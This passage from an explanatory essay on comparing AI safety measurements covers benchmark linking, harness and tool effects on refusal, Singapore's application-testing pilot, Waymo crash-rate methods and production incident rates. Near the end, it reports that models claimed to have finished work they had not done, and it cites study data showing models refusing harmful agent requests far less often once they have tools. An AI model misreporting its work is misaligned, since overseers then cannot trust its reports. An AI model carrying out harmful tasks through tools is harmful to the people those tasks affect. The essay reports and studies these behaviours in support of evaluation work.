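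Zhang and colleagues found that one trait explained most of the differences between models in this test. The eight-benchmark study found several traits, but it also covered truthfulness and over-refusal, so the two findings are compatible. The evidence for a single trait was much weaker in a second multilingual test.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tests whether difficulty and discrimination carry over when a test is translated. The researchers gave about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters a mathematics test in 11 languages and a general knowledge test in seven. For the mathematics test, Kendall's W, which measures how closely the rankings of questions agree across languages, was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.09. A short test of the questions that discriminate best in English may therefore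 work poorly in another language.

Using the most stable quarter of the questions as anchors, the researchers found that 48.3% of the mathematics questions they tested and 31.8% of the knowledge questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For these questions, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average. The figures come from capability tests, so the share for safety tests could be quite different. They still suggest that anyone linking tests across languages should check each anchor item as well as the overall ranking.

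The groups can also be developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall HarmBench strictness, the two groups still differed on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on the relevant kind of request. We would expect this if models reached the same overall score in different ways, for example by refusing more requests about copyright and fewer about cybercrime. With only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, the analysis cannot rule out real differences between the developers on particular topics.

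### A Rosetta Stone for capability benchmarks

The largest efforts to link AI tests concern capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so many pairs of models had few or no tests in common. The researchers treated each benchmark as one large item:

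score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which plays the part of discrimination. Models that took several benchmarks link them together, and the researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, had to choose the zero point and the unit, since the data determine neither. It gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated index that instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Equal improvements in raw scores can thus represent very different gains in capability.

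A single number for each model predicted most results fairly well. However, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills instead of one. The single-number method has other weaknesses. Splitting one benchmark in two roughly doubles its influence, and the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark is probably too high while few models do well on it.

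In April 2026, Anthropic used a version of the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to Epoch's public data. Few models or tests appeared in both collections to link them, so the company warned that its scores were not directly comparable with the public ones. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the new model, which made its position on the scale uncertain.

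### Whether the method works for safety

A safety version would remove one mismatch between tests, the difference in how strict their judges are. If one test's judge is stricter with every system, that test's items will come out as harder, and the trait estimates will account for that. A judge that errs more often on one system would still distort that system's estimate.

Conflict between traits is harder to handle. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put all the items from their eight benchmarks on one scale, HarmBench aligned with it at +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. An index built this way would mostly rank models by how readily they refuse. Separate scales for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would avoid this, and buyers could weigh the two to suit their intended use.

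Usable scores are also scarce. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, but average pass rates on three of HELM Safety's refusal tests are already 92–94%. The operators of harder tests, such as FORTRESS and Gray Swan's tracker, would need to test more systems in common before anyone could link their results.

Training can weaken the link between test sets. In the earlier example, the reference system passed 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones. Suppose its developer had trained it on requests like the hard ones, so that it passed 50% of them. The hard items would then seem only 1 unit harder than the easy ones, and B's lead over A would disappear even though neither assistant had changed. Capability benchmarks have this problem too, but it may be worse for safety benchmarks because developers can add specific refusals quickly. Using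 several reference systems from different developers would make such a change easier to spot, and keeping the anchor items private would make it harder to train on them.

The estimates are also unstable when only a small number of models are tested, whereas human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used one half to choose the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items. In the other half, those items had only 38% of their original discrimination. Statistical adjustments that discourage extreme estimates raised the figure to 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues stress that difficulty and discrimination describe items only relative to the models tested, so a scale calibrated on this year's models may not suit next year's.

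Many of the models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Thirty-six of the 192 models in the eight-benchmark study came from Alibaba, and an item may appear to discriminate well only because it separates one developer's models from the rest. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) partly addresses this by dividing the developers into two groups and scoring each group's models on items chosen using only the other group's responses.

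The method predicts less well for models from a new developer. Zhang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn and predicted which of those models' responses would be safe. Their full model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.834, slightly below the 0.863 from using the average safe rate of the other models on the same request in the same language. When they left out a random selection of responses instead, the full model scored 0.939 and the best simple method 0.894. A linked score is therefore least trustworthy for a new developer's first model, and a tester should run that model on some items from both tests before relying on the score.

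## The same model in different applications

Most public safety tests score a model, sometimes together with its developer's filters. Customers, however, use the model within an application that has its own harness, users and purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say how safe a model is without specifying where and how people will use it.

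"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" uses phishing as its main example. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and link to the details. An honest email could contain the same words. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model that writes the email doesn't have access to that page. To prevent the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to prevent it from writing any emails.

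On this view, a test of the model alone leaves out much of what determines the harm: who is asking, what they will do with the answer, which tools the model controls, and whether a defence such as an email scanner protects the victim. A single score therefore cannot be right for every application. Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents, and they exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

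Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures still belong in the model. That claim is about where to intervene, whereas people who compare models need to claim that a model keeps some tendencies across applications. For example, a model that flatters users in a chat window may also flatter them in a tax adviser's software.

Testers can check whether models' tendencies persist across applications by giving several models the same items in several applications. If the tendencies persist, the models' safety ranking should stay roughly the same, although all of them may do worse in one application than in another. If safety depends mostly on the combination of model and application, the ranking will change. Two studies from autumn 2026 come close to this experiment, but they vary only the harness or the tools, not the whole application.

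### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026, both directly and in three harnesses. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, but added one benchmark and one model later. The items came from four benchmarks: 800 on social bias (BBQ), 817 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench), and 500 on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed). After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

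| Set-up | How it works | Safe responses | Change from direct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model receives the item and answers it | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

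(Differences here and below come from unrounded figures.) The map-reduce drop (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1 points) amounts to one more unsafe response for every 14 items. The other two harnesses passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 points. From these averages alone, a company might conclude that it could put any of the six models into a ReAct or multi-agent harness without retesting it.

### How an average near zero can mislead

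Large changes can cancel out and leave an average close to zero. On the sycophancy items, the average effect of map-reduce was only +0.4 points. The table gives the share of responses in which each model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because a different Gemini model had answered those items.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
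| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on the same items, and their changes differed by 35.6 points. A company deploys one of these models, so the average change of +0.4 across all five is almost useless to it.

Changes on different benchmarks can also cancel out. The multi-agent harness lowered the average BBQ score by about 7.5 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by about 4.1, which helped bring its overall effect close to zero. BBQ asks questions about people in a short passage, and some passages do not contain the answer. The harness's critic had instructions to look for bias and other faults. With the critic, the models did slightly better when the passage did not contain the answer, but their accuracy fell from 84.9%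 to 67.9% when it did. This loss of accuracy would harm an application that summarises witness statements, even if none of its answers were prejudiced.

Some differences between models persisted. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Opus was the safest of the five models with complete results in every set-up. However, its lead over the next model shrank from 11.8 points in direct use to 1.8 under map-reduce, and Llama rose from last place to second. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, which could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

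### Multiple choice or free text

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, while chatbot users usually write freely. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and collected 4,400 responses.

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
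| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the response format moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Some of that may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the free text. The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. GPT-5.2 did in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), and Opus did in free text (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

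Format also helps explain the map-reduce result. When the model splits a multiple-choice item into sub-questions, it usually leaves out the lettered options. Gringras found signs of options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs to any of the three later steps that answer the sub-questions. Putting the options back recovered 40–91% of the loss for four models on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA items, but none for Llama.

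An application whose users never send lettered options would not lose points for this reason. But splitting a task could remove other context that a model needs to recognise harm, just as the writer of a phishing email never sees the web page. Gringras did not test harmful tasks like that.

### The reliability of one overall score

A buyer might still hope that averaging over enough benchmarks and harnesses would produce a dependable overall score for each model. The generalisability coefficient measures how far such an average would keep the models apart if the tester had chosen other benchmarks and harnesses of the same kind:

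G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error))

V(model) is the variance between the models' true averages, and V(error) is the variance from the choice of benchmarks and harnesses. G is 1 if that choice makes no difference to how the models compare, and 0 if the models' true averages are all the same. Gringras estimates G at 0.251. The estimated V(model) means that models typically differ from the mean by about 2.6 percentage points, and G then implies a typical error of about 4.5 points. Much of the error arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise G only to 0.51.

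However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). Gringras calculated it by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five with complete results, allowing repeats, and recalculating G each time. Opus averaged 80.5% across the set-ups, and the other four averaged between 66.8% and 70.5%. About a third of the draws leave Opus out (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the models in those draws have similar averages, which probably explains why the interval reaches zero.

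The interval shows that five models are too few to tell whether an overall score is worthless, so a company could not use this average to justify releasing a model. The coefficient does not apply to narrower comparisons. The difference between two models on one benchmark in one harness can be precise even if the overall average is unreliable.

### Refusal when a model has tools

A harness that lets a model act may change its behaviour more than one that only rearranges its reasoning. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from AgentHarm under several conditions. In one, the models answered in ordinary chat. In another, they could see the relevant tools but were told to reply in prose. In a third, they were told to use the tools. The table gives refusal rates for five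 of the models.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Telling the models to use tools lowered the refusal rates of all eight models by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Showing them the tools without this instruction accounted for 23–62% of the drop. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but gave it no tools had little consistent effect.

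Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B would look equally strict in a chat test, but with tools, one refused about a tenth of the requests and the other more than three quarters. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the published refusal rates in chat and with tools is only 0.24, which is compatible with no relation given so few models.

The models could still largely recognise harmful requests when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a detector to the models' internal activity during chat, and it still separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool condition (areas under the ROC curve of 0.76–0.91). But the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in chat, even when the requests were equally harmful by this measure.

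The wording of the requests differed slightly between conditions, and so did the scoring. A language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked for tool calls. These differences may explain some of the drop, but probably not a drop as large as 84 points. The leading commercial agents may behave differently, because all the models tested were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could.

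### Testing applications in Singapore

If a bare model's test results do not carry over to an application, someone has to test the application itself. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations' applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the organisations chose the risks that mattered most to them. Inaccuracy was a priority risk for at least 15 of the 17, but the other risks they chose and the metrics used depended on what each application was for.

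| Application | Risk | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex and race |
| Airport chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Bank's email drafter | Inaccuracy | Rate of invented or contradictory statements |
| Public health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points for blocking requests outside its policy |

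No formula could turn these four metrics into a ranking. Standard benchmarks helped little, and testers used them mainly to check for general risks such as toxic content. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, and most used only a few hundred test cases. The organisers did not ask for the results, so the pilot provides evidence about how to test applications but not about which ones are safe.

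IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) provides voluntary guidance based on this experience. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Developers first identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, then run the tests and compare the results with the thresholds. IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

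The kit recommends public benchmarks where many applications share a context, partly to give similar applications a common reference point. It suggests AILuminate for undesirable content in a Western setting. It offers no standard benchmark for biased decisions or data leakage, because those depend on what the application decides and which data it can access.

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Samples of this size can reveal common faults but not rare ones.

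### Two clinical examples

One application in the pilot summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital and recommends when each patient should return for surveillance. The main risks were wrong facts and wrong recommendations. The testing firm, SoftServe, used historical records that needed some fresh annotation, and worked with a medical practitioner. It compared three things with a reference:

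- the final summary and recommendation, with an expert's version;
- the facts that the model extracted from the reports, with the correct facts;
- the recommendation, with the one that those facts imply under the decision tree in the medical guideline.

If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault is in how the application uses the guideline. A score for the final text alone would not show where the fault is, and could hide a dangerous mistake by giving every fact the same weight. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report, where a wrong number of polyps may make an otherwise good summary unusable.

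The hospital's test covers one application. IatroBench, another preregistered test by Gringras, gives several models the same clinical cases and measures harm from leaving out useful information. All five models that it could test gave less information when a case was worded as a patient's question than when it was worded as a doctor's consultation. Because every model shifted in the same direction, comparisons between them might still be valid, but a score based on doctors' wording would overstate how much information any of them gives patients. An omission also may not lead to injury, since a missing dosing schedule may endanger a patient who cannot reach a doctor but make no difference to one who can.

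### Comparing two applications

The children's tutor and the hospital pharmacists' tool in the earlier example run on the same model. To compare their safety, a tester should begin by listing the hazards of each separately, based on who uses it, what data and tools it can access, and who could get hurt.

Some hazards will be on both lists. A hazard counts as shared only if the same response would be wrong in both applications, as when a response reveals another user's personal data. Answering a question about lethal doses is not a shared hazard, because it may be wrong in only one of them. For the shared hazards, the tester can give both applications the same items, leave each application's normal filters and instructions in place, and have the same judge score the responses. Analysing the results in pairs then makes the comparison more precise. To find the cause of a difference, the tester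 can switch off one component at a time, as IMDA suggests, and repeat the test.

The remaining hazards need their own items and their own thresholds, which the tester should set in advance. The results might look like this:

| Hazard | Tutor | Pharmacists' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals another user's data | 2% | 1% |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a file | 4% | 6% |
| Shows content unsuitable for children | 3% | not applicable |
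| States a wrong dose | not applicable | 1% |

The first two rows support direct comparisons. The tool protects personal data better on these items, and the tutor is better at ignoring hidden instructions. The other two rows show only whether each application meets its own standard. If the tester later counts incidents in real use, they will need to adjust the counts for the different mix of requests each application receives.

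Averaging the columns would give 3% for the tutor and about 2.7% for the tool, which makes the tool look slightly safer. But averaging gives a wrong dose the same weight as an unsuitable joke. The result also depends on how many hazards the tester lists. If the developer added a test for rude language that the tool always passed, the tool's average would fall to 2% even though the tool hadn't changed. The hospital would do better to look at the 1% rate of wrong doses and find out how many of those errors its pharmacists would catch.

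## Accident and incident rates in real use

A test can show that an assistant states a wrong dose, but not whether a pharmacist catches it or a patient takes it. Records of real use can show whether anyone was hurt, and they cover situations that no tester thought to include. Unlike in a trial of harnesses, researchers using these records can't control who uses which system or for what.

A count of harms means little by itself, since a popular product will have more of them. The remedy is to divide by exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred:

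rate = harmful events / exposure

Exposure might be miles driven, conversations held or patients treated.

### Adjusting for the mix of use

Suppose assistants A and B have each held 100,000 conversations, and somebody has traced every harm that followed.

| | Ordinary chats | Medical chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harms / chats | 9 / 90,000 | 20 / 10,000 | 29 / 100,000 |
| A: rate per 10,000 | 1.0 | 20 | 2.9 |
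| B: harms / chats | 1 / 20,000 | 120 / 80,000 | 121 / 100,000 |
| B: rate per 10,000 | 0.5 | 15 | 12.1 |

B has the lower rate in both kinds of chat, but its overall rate is four times A's. This is because medical chats are much riskier and make up 80% of B's use but only 10% of A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Direct standardisation removes the effect of the mix by applying the same mix to both systems. The analyst chooses a weight w for each kind of use, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

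standardised rate = sum of (w × rate for that kind of use)

With equal weights, A's rate is (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5 per 10,000 and B's is (0.5 + 15) / 2 = 7.75. A hospital where 90% of chats are medical would get 18.1 for A and 13.6 for B. B has the lower rate with any weights because its rate is lower in both columns. If each assistant were better at one kind of chat, the ranking would depend on the weights, and a buyer should use weights that match its own traffic.

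Standardisation corrects only for differences that the analyst has recorded. If B's medical users were also sicker than A's, the comparison would still be unfair to B. Standardisation can also rely on groups with very little data. B's rate for ordinary chats is based on a single harm, and the 95% interval for the standardised gap of 2.75 runs from about −1.9 to 7.4, so chance could explain B's lead.

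### How Waymo builds a human crash rate

Accident-rate comparisons are most developed for driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers at 3.77, so its own rate is 82% lower.

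The 0.67 is fairly easy to calculate, because federal rules require companies to report these crashes. The 3.77 takes more work. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. Crash rates also vary within a county, so it weights each area by the miles its own cars drive there. This is standardisation by area instead of by kind of chat.

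The comparison must also count the same kinds of crashes for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo had to report even light contact for most of this period, and in 41% of its reported crashes, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would report such crashes to the police. Waymo therefore compares only crashes above some level of severity, such as those with an injury or an airbag deployment.

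Human drivers fail to report many injuries too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The correction is a national average, and Waymo accepts that reporting may differ between cities. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

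Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. US police reports for 2022 show 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make an average fleet look 74% worse than average.

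### An independent count

Waymo's researchers developed this method in papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Waymo stands to gain from a favorable result. For a long time hardly anyone else repeated the analysis, although The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* pointed out that the data were available.

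In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It accounted for unreported crashes by removing the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adjusting the human figures. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents from all companies between 2021 and 2024. They excluded about a quarter, mostly because the car was off the public road, a human was driving or there was no real crash. They then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in 159 cases, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver.

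Waymo's 64 crashes in 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60–75%). Its rate of injury crashes is 81% lower, but that figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, and the severity of another seven is unknown. If all seven caused injuries and none of the human crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would still be 72%.

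The mix of cities hardly affects the 68% figure, although it comes from pooled totals and so could in principle be subject to Simpson's paradox. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while human drivers covered almost as many miles in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives an expected 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. Adjusting for both city and year gives 69%.

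Location within a city can matter far more. The table compares the two estimates of human drivers' injury crashes per million miles.

| | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

(The middle column divides the IIHS rate by 0.68.) The estimates agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's estimate for San Francisco is more than three times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its estimate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach matches its cars' driving better if its map data are right, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting. The IIHS figures imply about 76% fewer.

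For crashes of all severities, the IIHS reduction in San Francisco is only 35%. This may be partly because California's police records omit many crashes that only damage property, which is why Waymo (2025) stopped displaying that comparison on its website. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, which is consistent with minor crashes missing from San Francisco's records. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting probably adds to the difference.

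### Slow streets, empty cars and new software

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects many of the objections to these comparisons. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, argues that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures only partly addresses this objection. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for it.

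Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect among the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies. Someone was hurt in 14% of crashes involving an empty car and 44% of those involving an occupied one, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. That gap concerns only how bad a crash is once it happens, so empty cars do not necessarily explain the same share of Waymo's 82% reduction. Waymo's best reply is the airbag figure, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

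Liu and Koopman also object to pooling miles from different software versions. Koopman suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that safety researchers often pool versions, that most of the miles are recent, and that it assesses each release separately before deployment. Resetting would be practical for measuring common injuries but not severe ones. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over 10 million miles, while Waymo would have about seven at its past rate, which is a clear difference. But human drivers would have only about two crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, so even if Waymo had none, that would be weak evidence that it has fewer of them.

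Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that the safety figures need to come with information about the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo says an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash rate reflects the whole system, including those staff, and could change if each person had to help more cars.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but a low one for judging how safe a car could be. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used a tougher baseline, human drivers in recent car models. In that study, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

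### Deaths are too rare to compare

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a much less favourable calculation. By January 2026 Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so Waymo's rate looks worse than average.

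Two events are too few to support that conclusion. A fleet with the average human rate would average 1.6 deaths over that distance and would have two or more about 47% of the time. The calculation also mixes units, because a death in a collision between two human drivers counts once against the miles of both cars, while a death in a collision with a Waymo counts against Waymo's miles alone. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. They show 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, 2.8 fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's mileage, and there were two. Waymo's result is slightly worse than average by the first measure and slightly better by the second, but chance could explain either difference.

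Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Waymo instead groups deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer such crashes than for human drivers, based on about three crashes compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. If that human estimate is right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85–99%, but this is weak evidence about deaths alone.

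A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's nationwide rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Waymo had three such crashes, and the for-hire drivers had 16 over far more miles. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three, in which a human driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and pushed one of them into an empty, stationary Waymo. Without that crash, the ratio would be 1.0. It would be unfair to exclude it without also checking who caused the for-hire drivers' 16, but a ratio that one crash can change this much is not informative. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions.

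### Other companies' cars

These figures do not apply to Waymo's competitors. US companies must report crashes but not miles driven (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. The 159 crashes in the IIHS study included 50 by Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, and 10 by Zoox. Zoox's count may be lower only because its cars drove fewer miles.

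Where mileage was available, crash rates differed greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used distances reported to California regulators, about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. In San Francisco, Cruise's crash rate was well above that of human drivers, and Waymo's was below it.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as Jang did. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. This comparison cannot show who crashes more often, because a small share of a large total may still be a large number.

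Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which treats the number of times a car is hit from behind as a rough measure of how much it is on the road. Driverless cars struck other cars about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human-driven cars strike and are struck equally often. The method assumes that a car's own driving does not affect how often others hit it, so a robotaxi that was hit more often because it braked abruptly would look safer than it is.

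Jang's checks also show the danger of relying on companies' own accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' written descriptions classified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in just seven of those crashes.

### Incident lists for language models

Public records for language models are much thinner. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Both rely heavily on news reports. They help people discover what can go wrong, and testers can turn incidents into new test items. But neither records how much people used the system involved.

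Suppose an incident database lists 30 incidents for one chatbot and 10 for another. If the first chatbot held 10 billion conversations and the second held 1 billion, their rates are 3 and 10 incidents per billion conversations, so the first has the lower rate despite having more incidents. News coverage also distorts the counts, because journalists are more likely to report a failure by a famous product. A rising count may reflect more harm, more use or more press interest.

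Reporting laws do not necessarily solve this. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but not how many conversations users have with their systems. The federal rules for driverless cars have the same gap. An analyst could still use Jang's approach and compare the mix of incidents, such as the share involving self-harm, but would have to assume that the press covers each product's failures in the same way.

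### Rates from production traffic

Developers can see their own traffic, and some have published rates. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is over a million people a week. The figure is a rate based on a known number of users, but it measures the users' condition rather than harm done by the system. A rival with a rate of 0.3% wouldn't necessarily be less safe, because it might attract more people in distress.

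A safety comparison requires knowing the share of those conversations in which the assistant responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80% across several areas of mental health. This is useful evidence about OpenAI's progress, but it can't be used to rank OpenAI against another company, which would have its own standards and judge.

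In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published a broader study that used an automated classifier on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The classifier flagged roughly one in 1,300 as having a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. A transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do, so this is a rate of potential rather than confirmed distortion. The rate is also low enough that wrongly flagging just 0.08% of harmless conversations could account for all of it.

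Comparisons between models from the same developer are more reliable. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that deceptive responses, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done, had fallen from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. It measured both rates on a set of conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, so that a change in users would not be mistaken for a change in the model.

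OpenAI described a related method in December 2025. The developer removes identifying details from past conversations, has a new model write the next response, and counts the failures. Because the prompts come from real users, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. The developer can then compare the predicted failure rate with the rate after release, which is the most direct check on whether a test score matches real use. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without access to the conversations.

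### What companies would need to publish

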